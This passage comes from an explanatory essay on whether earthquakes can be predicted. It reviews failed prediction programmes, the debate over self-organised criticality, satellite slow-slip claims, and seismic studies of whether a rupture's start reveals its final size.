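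The Parkfield experiment tested whether earthquakes recur regularly, not whether Bak's theory is right. If the fault had behaved like Dalton and Corcoran's sheared grains in their supercritical state, the time since the last earthquake would have been a good predictor of the next. In *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, Zhuang and Sornette (2026) give the experiment's failure as one of several reasons why seismologists now think the idea of regular, same-sized earthquakes oversimplifies how faults behave.

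Japan went further than any other country in acting on a prediction. In 1976 several seismologists warned that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 was due in the Tokai district, about 150 km west of Tokyo. Parliament passed a law that allowed the prime minister to announce that the earthquake would strike within three days. The announcement would close schools and motorways and start evacuations. Geller recalled in the Caltech interview that the authorities rehearsed this on television every 1 September. Police cars with sirens rushed six experts to the meteorological agency, where they examined invented anomalies and notified the prime minister.

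The rehearsals disappeared from television after an earthquake devastated Kobe in 1995. Nobody had issued a long-term prediction for the fault that broke there, or for the faults behind the Loma Prieta, Landers and Northridge earthquakes in California and the 1993 earthquake at Okushiri Island in Japan. In 2018 the Japanese government conceded, in what Geller called "very obscure language", that it could not really give such warnings. The experts may now say only that a great earthquake has become somewhat more likely than usual. The predicted Tokai earthquake has still not happened.

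The longest dispute was over a Greek method called VAN, named after the initials of the physicists Varotsos, Alexopoulos and Nomicos. In 1981 they began issuing predictions based on electrical signals in the ground. Some of these signals turned out to come from industrial sources. Others supposedly reached the instruments from more than 100 km away, which would require paths through the rock that conduct electricity far better than Greek geology allows.

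The most telling test compared the dates of VAN's predictions with the dates of earthquakes. The predictions matched the earthquakes before them much better than those after them, because the group tended to issue predictions when seismic activity was already high. Earthquakes cluster in time, so anyone who makes predictions during active periods will have some successes, even without electrical signals. Nevertheless, a news item in Physics Today credited Varotsos with predicting most recent major earthquakes in Greece. The director of the institute that monitors them called this "completely wrong" in a letter to the magazine, *Claims of Success in Using Geoelectrical Precursors to Predict Earthquakes Are Criticized*.

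A group of researchers who believed in prediction also tested the evidence. They drew up criteria for a valid precursor: a precise definition of the anomaly, a stated signal-to-noise ratio, detection at more than one station, and disclosure of failures as well as successes. They invited nominations and received 31. None met all the criteria, though the group put three on a preliminary list. Geller and colleagues reasonably took this as strong evidence against prediction, since people presumably nominated their best cases. But it is evidence about the quality of the claims, and a real precursor could also fail the test if only one station was near enough to record it.

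### The published replies

Max Wyss, a geophysicist at the University of Alaska, was the paper's most thorough critic. In *Cannot Earthquakes Be Predicted?* he wrote that between 10 and 30 per cent of large earthquakes have foreshocks, which are smaller earthquakes days to months beforehand. He thought foreshocks were symptoms of a process leading up to the main rupture, which other measurements might also detect. Geller and colleagues answered that nobody can tell a foreshock from an ordinary small earthquake until the larger one has happened. Precise strain measurements also showed that any change in the ground between foreshocks and main shock must be extremely subtle.

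Wyss's more important objection was about stored energy. If earthquakes were random, he argued, the crust would have to be close to failure everywhere and at all times, and each earthquake would have to release only a small part of the available energy. Measurements from Hawaii suggested otherwise. The ground there had been compressed for decades before a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in 1975, which released as much strain as had built up. A place that has just released its strain should not be ready for another earthquake of that size.

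Geller and colleagues replied that real earthquakes are too irregular to predict accurately from strain measurements. Both sides could be right. Strain may show that a region is ready for a large earthquake without showing which year or decade it will happen, and Geller and colleagues were asking for a warning accurate enough to justify an evacuation.

They also rejected the physical mechanism that had inspired much of the optimism of the 1970s. Rocks in the laboratory swell slightly before they break, and researchers had reported that seismic waves changed speed by 10 to 20 per cent before some earthquakes, as such swelling would imply. Later studies found that these changes were artefacts. An apparent uplift of the ground near Palmdale, California, which Wyss himself had explained by swelling, was also an artefact.

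Arthur Lerner-Lam, a seismologist at Columbia University, objected to the way both sides framed the question. In *Predictable Debate* (Lerner-Lam, 1997), he argued that refuting one method does not discredit the whole field. He wanted seismologists to follow the example of climate scientists, who had taught the public to distinguish forecasts of trends from forecasts of tomorrow's weather.

Nature held a seven-week online debate in 1999 on whether reliable prediction of individual earthquakes is a realistic goal. Main, in *Tek Tek Depremleri Güvenilir bir Şekilde Öndeyilemek Gerçekçi bir Hedef mi?*, the Turkish translation of his opening text, set out four levels of prediction:

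- a hazard that stays constant over time, which is enough for building codes and insurance
- a hazard that changes over time, for example because earthquakes cluster
- a forecast based on precursors, which would give the probability of a particular earthquake weeks or months ahead
- a prediction of time, place and size precise enough for a planned evacuation

He wrote that few seismologists would defend the last as a realistic goal for the medium term. He also wrote that 30 false alarms in three years had disrupted power supplies and business in China, and that the government there had banned unofficial predictions.

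One geophysicist in the debate called earthquake prediction "the alchemy of our times" (reported in the New Statesman, 2001), while others thought there were still too few measurements to call earthquakes unpredictable. Zhuang and Sornette credit the debate with moving the field from asking whether earthquakes can be predicted to measuring how predictable they are.

### A forecast from stored stress

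Stuart Crampin of the British Geological Survey and Yuan Gao of the China Earthquake Administration attacked the theoretical argument directly in *Earthquakes can be stress-forecast* (2010). They pointed out that a large earthquake can happen only where the rock has stored enough energy for one. They therefore proposed monitoring stress in the surrounding rock rather than looking for signs on the fault itself.

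Crampin and Gao's method uses shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. Rock contains tiny fluid-filled cracks that line up with the stress. A shear wave passing through them splits into two waves that travel at different speeds, and the delay between the two changes as stress alters the cracks. Crampin and Gao reported that the delay rises while stress builds up and often falls shortly before an earthquake, which they attributed to cracks joining along the future fault. They also reported that the build-up lasts longer before larger earthquakes.

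They had found the rise in old records from before about 14 earthquakes, and nine of those records also showed the fall. The group recognised the pattern in time only once, before a magnitude 5 earthquake in Iceland in 1998. One success is weak evidence without a count of the times when the delay rose and no earthquake followed. The method also needs a steady supply of small earthquakes nearby to produce the shear waves, and many dangerous faults lack that supply.

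Crampin and Gao also relied on Ramos's pile of steel beads to show that critical systems can be forecast. The alarms in that experiment covered 62 per cent of the large avalanches, but Crampin and Gao described the predictions as correct 62 per cent of the time. Some sites in Bak's model are much closer to toppling than others, so they were also wrong to say that the model leaves no room for precursors because every site is equally likely to fail.

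Their physical point holds despite these mistakes. Nobody in the debate denied that a large earthquake needs a lot of stored energy. But if that much energy is nearly always present along a major fault, measuring it will not help forecasters tell a dangerous year from a quiet one.

### Whether the crust is critical

The main evidence for a critical crust was that earthquakes follow a power law, but that is not enough to show that the crust is critical. For example, a region could have 1,000 short faults that produce only magnitude 5 earthquakes, 100 longer ones that produce only magnitude 6, and 10 very long ones that produce only magnitude 7. If each fault broke once a century, the number of earthquakes would fall tenfold with each step in magnitude, exactly as in the Gutenberg–Richter law. Yet no small earthquake there could grow into a large one, and anyone who knew which fault had started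 to slip would know the final magnitude.

Real faults are less regular than those in the example, as Parkfield showed. But the example still shows that a catalogue for a whole region, or for the whole world, cannot establish that each fault in it is critical. Sykes and colleagues took a similar position, accepting that the crust is critical "only in an uninteresting way", on the scale of continents or the globe.

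Leon Knopoff of the University of California, Los Angeles, had raised a different doubt in 1995. He wrote in *The organization of seismicity on fault networks* that computer models of uniform faults produce a Gutenberg–Richter distribution only temporarily, after which the model's boundaries strongly influence the earthquakes. A power law in a few decades of records could likewise be temporary, since stress on the largest faults takes centuries to build up.

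Geller and colleagues also had evidence that does not depend on the power law. The 1992 Landers earthquake triggered small earthquakes 1,000 km or more away, so very slight disturbances must have been enough to start them. Kagan argued similarly that the many small earthquakes throughout any seismic zone show that an earthquake can start almost anywhere.

This is good evidence that much of the crust is close to failure, but it does not show that a failure could spread to any size. In the three-by-three sandpile with 23 grains, five of the nine sites were one grain from toppling, yet adding a grain could topple at most one site.

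The claim that the crust is self-organised critical remains plausible but unproved. A direct test would have to show that stress at distant points is correlated, and nobody can measure stress at enough points to do that.

Even if the crust is in a self-organised critical state, warning signs could exist. *Statistical Physics Approaches to Seismicity* (2008) treats a sandpile model on a hierarchy of faults, in which activity builds up before large events, as proof that precursors and long-term self-organised criticality can occur together. If the crust only approaches criticality from time to time, as Ramos's view implies, the signs might be clearer, because the approach would be a measurable change.

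Earthquakes can be easier to forecast when the system is nearer to criticality. Zhuang and Sornette analysed a standard statistical model in which each earthquake can trigger others, and the critical point comes when each triggers one more on average. Predictability rose with the average number each earthquake triggered, because more of the earthquakes came in clusters. This contradicts the simple idea that critical systems are unpredictable, although it applies to the timing of separate earthquakes and not to the growth of a single rupture.

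### Slow slip in satellite data

In the most prominent recent claim of a precursor, the geophysicists Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet reported in Science in 2023 that faults begin to slip slowly about two hours before a large earthquake. Slip on laboratory faults does accelerate in this way before they break, though usually for only about a microsecond.

Bletery and Nocquet collected 3,026 records from GPS stations within 500 km of 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. Each record gave the station's position every five minutes for 48 hours before the earthquake. No single record was precise enough to show slow slip, so they combined them all into one sum:

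*S*(*t*) = Σ **u**(*t*) · **g** / σ²

Here **u** is the station's measured movement, **g** is the movement expected if the fault were already slipping in the direction of the coming earthquake, and σ is the station's noise. Movement in the expected direction adds to the sum, and movement in the opposite direction subtracts from it. The sum varied without any pattern for 46 hours and then rose until the earthquakes struck. Bletery told Scientific American that its last value was about twice the highest value in the first 46 hours. Owen (2023) reported in *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?* that only 0.03 per cent of 100,000 sets of records from random times showed a rise as high and as steady.

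The method works by averaging out noise. If every record had independent noise, combining 3,026 equally useful records would reduce it by a factor of √3,026, or about 55. That fits Bletery's estimate, in *GPS satellites may be able to detect earthquakes before they happen*, that instruments would have to be some 50 times more sensitive to detect slip before a single earthquake. But neighbouring stations share errors from sources such as the satellites' orbits and the atmosphere, which averaging over those stations does not remove. If all the stations around each earthquake had identical noise, combining the 90 earthquakes would reduce it by a factor of only √90, or about nine.

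The geologists Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard investigated this weakness within days of publication. They used the published data and code to estimate the shared noise in each network. When they subtracted it, the two-hour signal disappeared.

In *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, Bletery and Nocquet (2024) confirmed this. For the 31 earthquakes with at least ten stations more than 200 km away, they treated the average movement of those distant stations as noise and subtracted it. No rise remained, and the subtracted noise showed a similar rise when they analysed it on its own.

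They responded that the subtraction may also remove real slip. When they added an artificial slip signal to records from the previous day and applied the same correction, the signal disappeared. With noise from other periods, however, the correction usually made the artificial signal easier to see. It did not do this for the signal in the real records, which is some evidence against slow slip, though not decisive.

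Another of Bletery and Nocquet's tests casts more doubt on the signal than the 0.03 per cent figure suggests. For each earthquake, they randomly swapped the expected movements among the stations. If the rise came from slip on the fault, pairing stations with the wrong movements should have destroyed it. But the last point was still typically 1.23 times the earlier maximum, compared with 1.79 times for the correct pairing. In 6.5 per cent of the shuffles, the rise was at least as large as the real one. They accept that shared noise may account for a significant part of the signal. The signal also weakened greatly when they left out the three earthquakes that contributed most to the sum.

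Their best evidence is that the rise depended on where they assumed the slip occurred and in which direction. It was strongest when they placed the slip at the true starting points of the earthquakes, and it faded when they moved the slip 100 km away or turned its direction by more than about 30 degrees. There is no obvious reason why shared noise would produce this pattern. However, they withdrew a related claim about an oscillation before the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan, and they now attribute that oscillation to noise. All their tests used position data processed by a single laboratory, so processing the same records independently would be a useful check.

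Finding slow slip before large earthquakes would be important, but it might not help forecast their size. Bletery and Nocquet studied only earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. If smaller ones begin with the same two hours of slip, the slip would indicate that an earthquake was coming, but not whether it would be large. It would count against Bak's claim only if it lasted longer, or covered a larger area, before larger earthquakes.

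Slow slip also often occurs without a large earthquake following it. In *Slow slip modulates low-frequency seismicity on the Parkfield segment*, Zali, Martínez-Garzón and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to find brief episodes of slow slip in measurements of ground strain near Parkfield, and found enough to compile a catalogue. Forecasters would need such catalogues to work out how often slow slip is a false alarm.

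Earthquakes may be easier to predict on some faults than on others. Liu, Liu and Tan (2026), in *Large Mendocino transform fault earthquakes' foreshock and aftershock characteristics*, describe faults on the ocean floor that slip mostly without earthquakes and are thought to have far more foreshocks than similar faults on land, probably because slow slip triggers the foreshocks. Detailed long-term records of these faults are scarce. Zhuang and Sornette concluded in July 2026 that nobody had consistently shown that precursors other than earthquakes improve forecasts, and that no forecasting agency had put them into routine use.

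### What the 1997 case needs from the theory

Only the claim that earthquakes are *inherently* unpredictable relies on self-organised criticality, and the theory does not fully support it. Geller and colleagues assumed that large events in a critical system do not arise from specific physical states. The Manna model is a counterexample, since its largest avalanches occur when the grid is unusually full, especially near the centre.

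In their October 1997 reply to Wyss, Aceves and Park, they made a version of the argument that did not rely on self-organised criticality. They compared an earthquake to a car crash, whose severity depends on unpredictable interactions between drivers, cars and other objects even after it has begun. Whatever model of earthquakes is correct, they argued, nobody knows the shape, strength and stress of a fault in enough detail to predict an earthquake's final size. The argument is sound as a claim about present knowledge, but seismic records can test whether the first seconds of a rupture contain information about its final size.

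Thomas Jordan, a seismologist at the University of Southern California, later distinguished the intrinsic predictability of earthquakes from people's ability to predict them, a distinction the 1997 paper had blurred. Zhuang and Sornette explain intrinsic predictability as the degree to which a fault system's present state and history determine its future, regardless of what anyone can observe. Bak's argument concerns what observers cannot measure, so it cannot show that earthquakes are intrinsically unpredictable. Jordan (2006) nonetheless wrote that no method could reliably predict destructive earthquakes a decade or less ahead.

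The failures of VAN and at Parkfield and Tokai, and the 31 inadequate nominations, are equally serious whether or not the crust is near a critical state. Geller and colleagues concluded from them that money should be spent on hazard estimates and strong buildings instead of on monitoring possible precursors. That advice doesn't depend on criticality either, but it does depend on how good a prediction has to be. They wanted a glaringly obvious signal that came before almost every large earthquake and almost never at other times. The failures give good reason to doubt that such a signal exists, but they do not rule out weaker signals that change the estimated probability of a large earthquake.

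In the Caltech interview, Geller said that no reputable scientist thinks earthquakes can be predicted today, but he called his belief that they never will be a "personal feeling" and "speculation about how science will evolve".

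## Seismic records: does the start of an earthquake reveal its final size?

Geller and colleagues' car-crash comparison was a claim about how earthquakes grow, which seismologists can test on recordings of past earthquakes. They compare only the first seconds of many recordings to see whether earthquakes that became large already looked different from those that stayed small.

### How a rupture grows

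An earthquake starts when a small area of a fault slips. This raises the stress on the surrounding rock, which may slip in turn, and the edge of the slipping area moves along the fault at up to about 3 km per second. The rupture stops where the stress is too low or the fault too strong. Kanamori (2004), in *The diversity of the physics of earthquakes*, pointed out that in many earthquakes the fault slips relatively little near the starting point and much more later, far from it.

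Seismologists follow this growth with a moment-rate curve, or source time function, which shows how much seismic moment the earthquake releases each second. They calculate it afterwards from the recorded waves. The curve climbs while the rupture grows and falls as the rupture dies out, and the area under it is the total moment. About 80 per cent of the curves in one catalogue have a single peak, according to *Source time functions of earthquakes based on a stochastic differential equation*.

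Two hypothetical earthquakes have moment rates that rise at the same steady pace and later fall at that pace, so each curve is a triangle. The first peaks after 10 seconds and the second after 40. The curves are identical for the first 10 seconds, but the second earthquake releases 16 times as much moment and is about 0.8 magnitude units larger.

If an earthquake's moment-rate curve is symmetrical, half of the total moment has been released by the peak. Doubling the moment adds only about 0.2 to the magnitude, so the final magnitude can be estimated quite well once the curve starts to fall. A forecast made halfway through a rupture therefore doesn't depend on any early sign of its final size. The dispute is about whether a forecast can be made sooner.

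### The cascade and preslip models

In 1995 the seismologists Ellsworth and Beroza described two ways in which an earthquake might start. In the preslip model, part of the fault first slides slowly, without giving off seismic waves, until the sliding area reaches a critical size and becomes unstable. Münchmeyer, Leser and Tilmann (2022) explain in *A probabilistic view on rupture predictability* that the size of this area, or the amount of slip in it, might then indicate the final magnitude from the start. Bletery and Nocquet looked for this kind of slow slip in satellite data.

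In the cascade model, every earthquake starts with the same kind of small break. The break may set off a larger patch next to it, which may set off an even larger one, and the earthquake's final size depends on where this process stops. This is close to Bak's picture of an avalanche. If the cascade model is right, the first seconds of a large earthquake should look just like those of a small one.

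Tripathy-Lang, in *A tale of time and magnitude*, describes strong determinism as the view that an earthquake's final size is settled as soon as it starts. Under weak determinism, the difference between large and very large earthquakes appears some seconds later, but well before the rupture ends. Many seismologists now look for this intermediate kind of determinism.

### The first few seconds

Olson and Allen made the best-known case for strong determinism in 2005. They measured the dominant period of the first four seconds of the P-wave, roughly how long one shake takes in the strongest part of the signal, and found that it was related to the final magnitude.

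*Earthquake magnitude and location estimation from real time seismic waveforms* (2021), an earlier paper by Münchmeyer's group, uses a model in which an earthquake's magnitude can be determined only after half of the rupture. Under this model, one second is enough to determine magnitudes up to about 5.7, and four seconds is enough up to about 7.0. A four-second window could therefore distinguish a magnitude 5 earthquake from a magnitude 7 even if the two had started identically.

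Colquhoun and Hawthorne (2023) raised this objection in *Early Parameters of Seismograms* and repeated the test on about 8,000 earthquakes, using windows from 0.3 to 4 seconds. The link between dominant period and magnitude weakened when they left out the smaller earthquakes, as we would expect if earthquakes that were already mostly over had produced much of it. Two other measures, the peak displacement of the ground and the sum of its squared velocity, were still related to magnitude in shorter windows, though less strongly.

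Meier, Heaton and Clinton (2016), in *Evidence for universal earthquake rupture initiation behavior*, also criticised many of the early studies for using small, hand-picked sets of earthquakes, a narrow range of magnitudes, or stations so far away that the waves had changed before reaching them. Any real difference at the start should be clearest close to the fault, so Meier and his co-authors used only stations within 25 km of where the earthquake began. This gave them 3,076 records of earthquakes of magnitude 4 to 8, mostly from Japan.

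For each record, the researchers tracked the largest vertical displacement so far, updating it every hundredth of a second. Background noise can hide the first faint movement and make an earthquake seem to start late, so they raised the noise in the quieter records to a common level. The starts of small and large earthquakes were statistically indistinguishable. Crane (2016) reported in *All earthquakes are created equal* that earthquakes above magnitude 6.5 took five to six seconds to differ significantly from those of magnitude 6. By then, most magnitude 6 earthquakes are over or nearly over.

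Diego Melgar, a seismologist who was not involved in the study, called it "a nail in the coffin for the deterministic model" (Morton, 2017, *Initial earthquake behavior does not predict outcome*). He added that the largest earthquakes usually start offshore, where there were hardly any instruments.

In *The hidden simplicity of subduction megathrust earthquakes* (2017), Meier, Ampuero and Heaton studied three collections of moment-rate curves for earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. Individual curves varied a great deal, but the median curve rose in a straight line and was nearly triangular, whatever the size of the earthquake. On this evidence, seismologists could not tell how large an earthquake will be until its rupture is about halfway through.

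### Ten to fifteen seconds

Melgar and Hayes (2017) proposed a middle position in *Systematic observations of the slip pulse properties of large earthquake ruptures*, which compared more than 150 reconstructed ruptures of magnitude 7 to 9. They treated each rupture as a pulse, in which each point on the fault slips briefly and then locks again, instead of sliding until the whole earthquake ends. In larger earthquakes each point slipped for longer, and large and very large events could be told apart statistically after about 15 seconds. This could happen if a wide pulse is harder to stop than a narrow one.

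Münchmeyer and colleagues doubt how much this result adds. Earthquakes up to magnitude 7.5 are about half over after 15 seconds, so it is not surprising that their size can be recognised by then. The comparison included few earthquakes above 7.5, and several of intermediate size also had long slip times.

Melgar and Hayes (2019), in *Characterizing large earthquakes before rupture is complete*, used more than 3,000 moment-rate curves to measure how fast the moment rate was climbing at fixed times after an earthquake began. At 2 and 5 seconds, the speed of the climb had no consistent relation with magnitude, but at 10 and 20 seconds the moment rate was climbing faster in larger earthquakes. Melgar warned in the University of Oregon's *UO-led study finds early indicator of an earthquake’s magnitude* that these were average patterns and that individual earthquakes vary.

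Meier, Ampuero and colleagues (2021), in *Apparent earthquake rupture predictability*, traced the trend to the way Melgar and Hayes had selected their data. An earthquake can contribute a measurement at 20 seconds only if it is still going. A typical earthquake a little above magnitude 7 lasts about 16 seconds, so only unusually long ones of that size remain in the sample. With a triangular curve, an earthquake that takes twice as long to release the same moment grows a quarter as fast. The smaller earthquakes in the sample therefore grew unusually slowly, while nearly all the great ones were still included, so the great ones seemed to accelerate faster.

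Melgar and Hayes had also measured "growth" in some earthquakes whose moment rate was already falling. When Meier and colleagues removed these measurements, the trend disappeared except in the first few seconds of the smallest earthquakes, where the curves are least reliable. They found a much weaker trend among earthquakes of similar duration, but argued that the data were not good enough to tell whether it was real.

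This criticism does not apply directly to the other half of the 2019 study, which used satellite positioning to measure how far the ground moved in 12 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. Temblor's *Can the size of a large earthquake be foretold* describes almost no movement in the first 10 seconds. The movements in the different magnitude groups began to separate between 10 and 15 seconds and were distinct by 20 to 25 seconds. Magnitude 9 earthquakes take minutes to finish, so this would be a useful early sign, but with only 12 earthquakes divided into several groups, there were only a few in the largest magnitude group.

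Other satellite studies are consistent with weak determinism and are evidence against strong determinism. *Geodetic Observations of Weak Determinism in Rupture Evolution of Large Earthquakes* reports that about five seconds of data were not enough to infer the final magnitude, but a few tens of seconds were enough to infer it before the rupture ended. Goldberg, Melgar and Bock (2019), in *Seismogeodetic P‐wave Amplitude*, combined satellite and seismic data for 14 earthquakes around Japan and found that P-wave amplitude did not reliably predict magnitude.

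### Large earthquakes with small twins

In 2019, the seismologist Satoshi Ide tested the cascade model differently, by looking for small earthquakes that had started in the same place as large ones. Tripathy-Lang (2019), in *Earthquake size is not foretold in the first second of rupture*, reports that he searched 15 years of records from the Japan Trench and compared 1,654 earthquakes above magnitude 4.5 with about 95,000 between magnitudes 2 and 4. He used only the first 0.2 seconds of each record because a magnitude 4 earthquake lasts less than that. The two earthquakes in each pair he compared had started so close together that their waves took nearly the same path to the same stations, so differences in the rock could not affect the comparison.

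Ide found 390 pairs of earthquakes with nearly indistinguishable records. He explained the similarity by proposing that small patches of fault are nested inside larger ones, and that a small patch can break alone or set off the patches around it.

Most of the large earthquakes had no such twin. They may still have started in the same way as small ones, since there may have been no small earthquake at the same spot in those 15 years. In the places where twins were found, the exact magnitude cannot be forecast from the first 0.2 seconds. But as Münchmeyer and colleagues point out, one kind of start could still lead to a large earthquake more often than another, even if both sometimes lead to small ones.

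Lu, Ide and Yue (2025), in *Feature of cascading rupture frequently observed in Northern California*, repeated the search on land. A summary, *Unraveling the Cascading Rupture of Northern California Earthquakes*, gives the results from about 75,000 records over 24 years. The study compared earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more with ones of magnitude 3 or less that had started within 100 metres of them, and found 125 extremely similar pairs and 1,939 very similar ones. On simple faults, 44 of the 55 large earthquakes had a small match, sometimes from as much as 24 years earlier or later. Matches were rare on complex faults. Lu and colleagues used the shape of the faults, not the seismic waves, to forecast how likely a small break is to cascade.

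*Immediate-foreshocks indicating a common cascading earthquake rupture* examines signals from foreshocks, the small earthquakes that come before larger ones, in the last 100 seconds before earthquakes on the Ridgecrest faults in California. Neither the strength of these foreshocks nor how long beforehand they came was clearly related to the size of the earthquake that followed.

### Earthquakes made of smaller ones

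Moment-rate curves are often bumpy. In *Earthquakes Within Earthquakes*, Danré, Yin and colleagues (2019) treated each bump as a subevent and asked whether the first few indicate the earthquake's final size. They fitted bell-shaped pulses to 3,395 curves from the SCARDEC database. Earthquakes below about magnitude 7 had three subevents on average, and larger ones had nearly six. Larger earthquakes also had larger subevents; a subevent's moment grew roughly as the total moment to the power 0.8.

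They attributed this to uneven stress. A strongly loaded patch makes a large subevent, and a large subevent is more likely to break through the weakly loaded area around it. They tested their method on the magnitude 7.5 earthquake that struck Palu, Indonesia, in 2018, which they had not used to derive the relation. After 1.8 seconds the rupture had released only as much moment as a magnitude 6.3 earthquake, but the method estimated a final magnitude of 7.2.

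The result for the whole database is much weaker. Estimates made within the first 20 per cent of the rupture's duration had a standard deviation of 0.52 magnitude units, or a factor of six in moment. If the magnitudes in the database follow the Gutenberg–Richter law with *b* = 1, they have a standard deviation of about 0.43. Always guessing the average magnitude, without using the waves, would then give a slightly smaller typical error, although it would be useless for recognising a great earthquake.

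Another problem is that Danré and colleagues counted a bump as a subevent only if it reached a tenth of the curve's highest point, which nobody can know until the earthquake is over. This rule discards small early bumps in large earthquakes but keeps equally small bumps in small ones, so it creates some of the relation they were looking for. They got the same scaling with other thresholds, but the problem remains if those also depend on the final peak. Münchmeyer and colleagues suspect that the database also hides small subevents inside large earthquakes.

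Danré and colleagues proposed a statistical forecast and did not claim that the first break determines everything that follows. Assessing such a forecast requires a way to measure a small change in the odds.

### Forecasting a whole range of magnitudes

Most of these studies fitted a line relating an early measurement to the final magnitude. This method can miss an important change in the chance of a great earthquake. If an early signal doubled that chance from 1 to 2 per cent, the best single estimate of the magnitude would hardly change.

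Münchmeyer and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to give a probability for every possible final magnitude, and to update it as the earthquake continued. They described three patterns that the forecasts might follow while the rupture was still growing:

- With no early information, the forecast simply follows the Gutenberg–Richter law above the size already reached.
- With partial information, it leans towards larger magnitudes in earthquakes that will become large.
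- With full information, it settles early on a narrow range around the true magnitude.

They trained one network on 3,514 SCARDEC curves from earthquakes of magnitude 5.4 to 9.1, always testing it on earthquakes left out of the training. They also tested it on two smaller collections with 190 and 119 large earthquakes. The network received five numbers at each point in time: the total moment so far, the current rate, the average rate, the highest rate so far and the current acceleration.

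Another network worked directly from seismic waves. It used about 750,000 P-wave recordings from distant stations, covering about 35,000 earthquakes. These waves keep detail up to about one cycle per second, some of which the moment-rate curves smooth away.

Münchmeyer and colleagues then averaged the forecasts for earthquakes of similar final size and looked for the time when each group separated from the larger ones:

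| Final magnitude | Separation in the moment-rate curves | Separation in the distant waves |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 to 7.0 | about 2 s | about 4 s |
| 7.0 to 7.5 | about 8 s | about 8 s |
| 7.5 to 8.0 | about 16 s | 16 to 25 s |
| 8.0 to 8.5 | 25 to 40 s | 16 to 25 s |

These times are close to half the usual duration of earthquakes in each group. For the first two seconds, the forecasts were nearly the same for every group, apart from earthquakes so short that they were already half over.

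Comparing earthquakes at fixed times does not separate how much they have already grown from how much they will still grow. Münchmeyer and colleagues therefore also compared earthquakes once they had released the same seismic moment. When earthquakes had reached the equivalent of magnitude 6.5, the network gave nearly identical forecasts for those that would end just above 7 and those that would end above 8. In both groups, the most likely final magnitude was about 0.2 units above the current one, with a steadily falling chance of anything larger.

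The forecasts did depend on whether the moment rate was rising or falling. When the rate was rising, much more growth was possible, and when it was high, the rupture would probably take longer to stop. Like the number of failures under way in the branching process, the current rate helps forecast the final size but does not determine it.

Even after the peak, the network could not predict that another patch of the fault would break. When the moment rate fell close to zero, it forecast that the earthquake was ending. If the rate then rose again, the network abruptly raised its estimate. A forecast made at half duration therefore depends on no further patch breaking, and an earthquake with several peaks can still grow larger than forecast.

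Münchmeyer and colleagues traced one apparent sign of early predictability to the way the SCARDEC database sets an earthquake's starting time. In the SCARDEC curves, the network gave larger earthquakes somewhat higher forecasts from the first second. The database sets the start at the moment the curve first exceeds a few per cent of its eventual peak. A great earthquake has a high peak, so its recorded start comes later, when the rupture is already well under way. The effect was absent from the two smaller collections, and it also disappeared when the team trained the network on one of them.

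They checked the wave data for similar leaks. Half a second before the P-wave arrived, the network's forecast was no better than the overall distribution of magnitudes, as it should be if nothing leaked. They also withheld the stations' positions, because the choice of stations was often a clue to the magnitude.

This study is the best evidence that small and large earthquakes grow alike, because its method could have detected a modest shift in the odds as well as an exact early signal. Bak's claim holds up well for the first half of a rupture but is too strong for the second half, when the range of likely final sizes is much narrower. The study cannot rule out a signal that only satellite measurements can detect, or one visible only near the fault, since seismic waves lose their highest frequencies before they reach distant stations.

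### Newer arguments for an early sign

Some researchers think the missing information is in the fault. *Improving Early Estimates of Large Earthquake's Final Fault Lengths and Magnitudes* (2020) bases its estimates on a fault's structural maturity (how far it has developed over its history of slip) and how that maturity varies along the fault. The study uses surface slip from 26 large continental earthquakes to derive an equation linking slip, maturity and rupture length. On average, the equation gave the final length and magnitude once a rupture had covered about 20 per cent of its final length.

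If this works for new earthquakes, it would give an estimate of final size well before the half-duration limit. But the study appears to test the equation on the same 26 earthquakes it was derived from. All of them were large, so the test does not show whether the equation could be used to identify a rupture about to stop early on a mature fault. A forecaster would also have no way of knowing when the 20 per cent point had arrived.

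The layout of a fault can limit a rupture. *Earthquakes big and small* (Nielsen, 2024) cites a survey of 22 earthquakes on faults with sideways steps between their segments. No rupture crossed a step wider than 4 km. At narrower steps, ruptures continued 25 times and stopped 17 times, so the chance of crossing was about 60 per cent. If each crossing were independent, a rupture would have about a 21 per cent chance of crossing three narrow steps. A map of the steps gives useful odds before an earthquake starts, but it can't show whether the rupture will cross a particular step.

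Nielsen's main argument is that large earthquakes may start more slowly. A rupture breaks out from an initial patch of length *L*c, and its front then moves at a speed of about

*v* = *C*(1 − *L*c/*L*)

where *L* is the length reached so far and *C* is the limiting speed, about 3 km per second. The front reaches half the limiting speed when the rupture has doubled its starting length. A patch of 100 metres has to grow to only 200 metres, but a patch of 3 km has to grow to 6 km. By Nielsen's estimate, most of the acceleration takes about a third of a second in the first case and 10 seconds in the second.

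A small fault has no room for a large initial patch, so a slow start suggests a large fault and a higher chance of a large earthquake. A fast start would be less informative, because a cascade can begin from a small patch on a large fault. Nielsen's equation agrees with computer simulations and laboratory ruptures, but the link with final magnitude still needs testing on earthquake catalogues.

In *The deterministic behaviour of earthquake rupture beginning*, Longobardi, Colombelli and Zollo (2026) report a pattern of this kind in earthquakes from around the world. According to *How do earthquakes begin?*, which summarises the research, they analysed thousands of records of earthquakes from magnitude 4 to 9. They plotted the logarithm of the ground's displacement against time and measured the initial slope. The slope reflects proportional growth, so a movement that grows from 1 to 10 units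 has the same slope as one that grows from 100 to 1,000 in the same time. On average, the slope was lower for larger earthquakes, and the difference appeared within the first second.

The small earthquakes in this comparison make the result hard to interpret. A magnitude 4 earthquake is over in less than 0.2 seconds, and one of magnitude 5.7 is about half over after one second, so a difference between these and a magnitude 8 is no evidence of an early sign of final size. A better test is whether the slope still differs between magnitude 6.5 and magnitude 8 earthquakes, and by how much in single earthquakes as well as on average. Distance could also produce part of the trend if the stations were farther from the large earthquakes on average, because waves lose their high frequencies as they travel and then rise more slowly.

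Münchmeyer and colleagues said that their distant records could neither confirm nor contradict an earlier result of this type from Colombelli's group. A much better test would apply their method to records made near the fault, using only earthquakes above magnitude 6. Laboratory evidence is mixed. Morad and colleagues found a clear early sign of final size in laboratory ruptures, while Pardo and colleagues found only a weak one.

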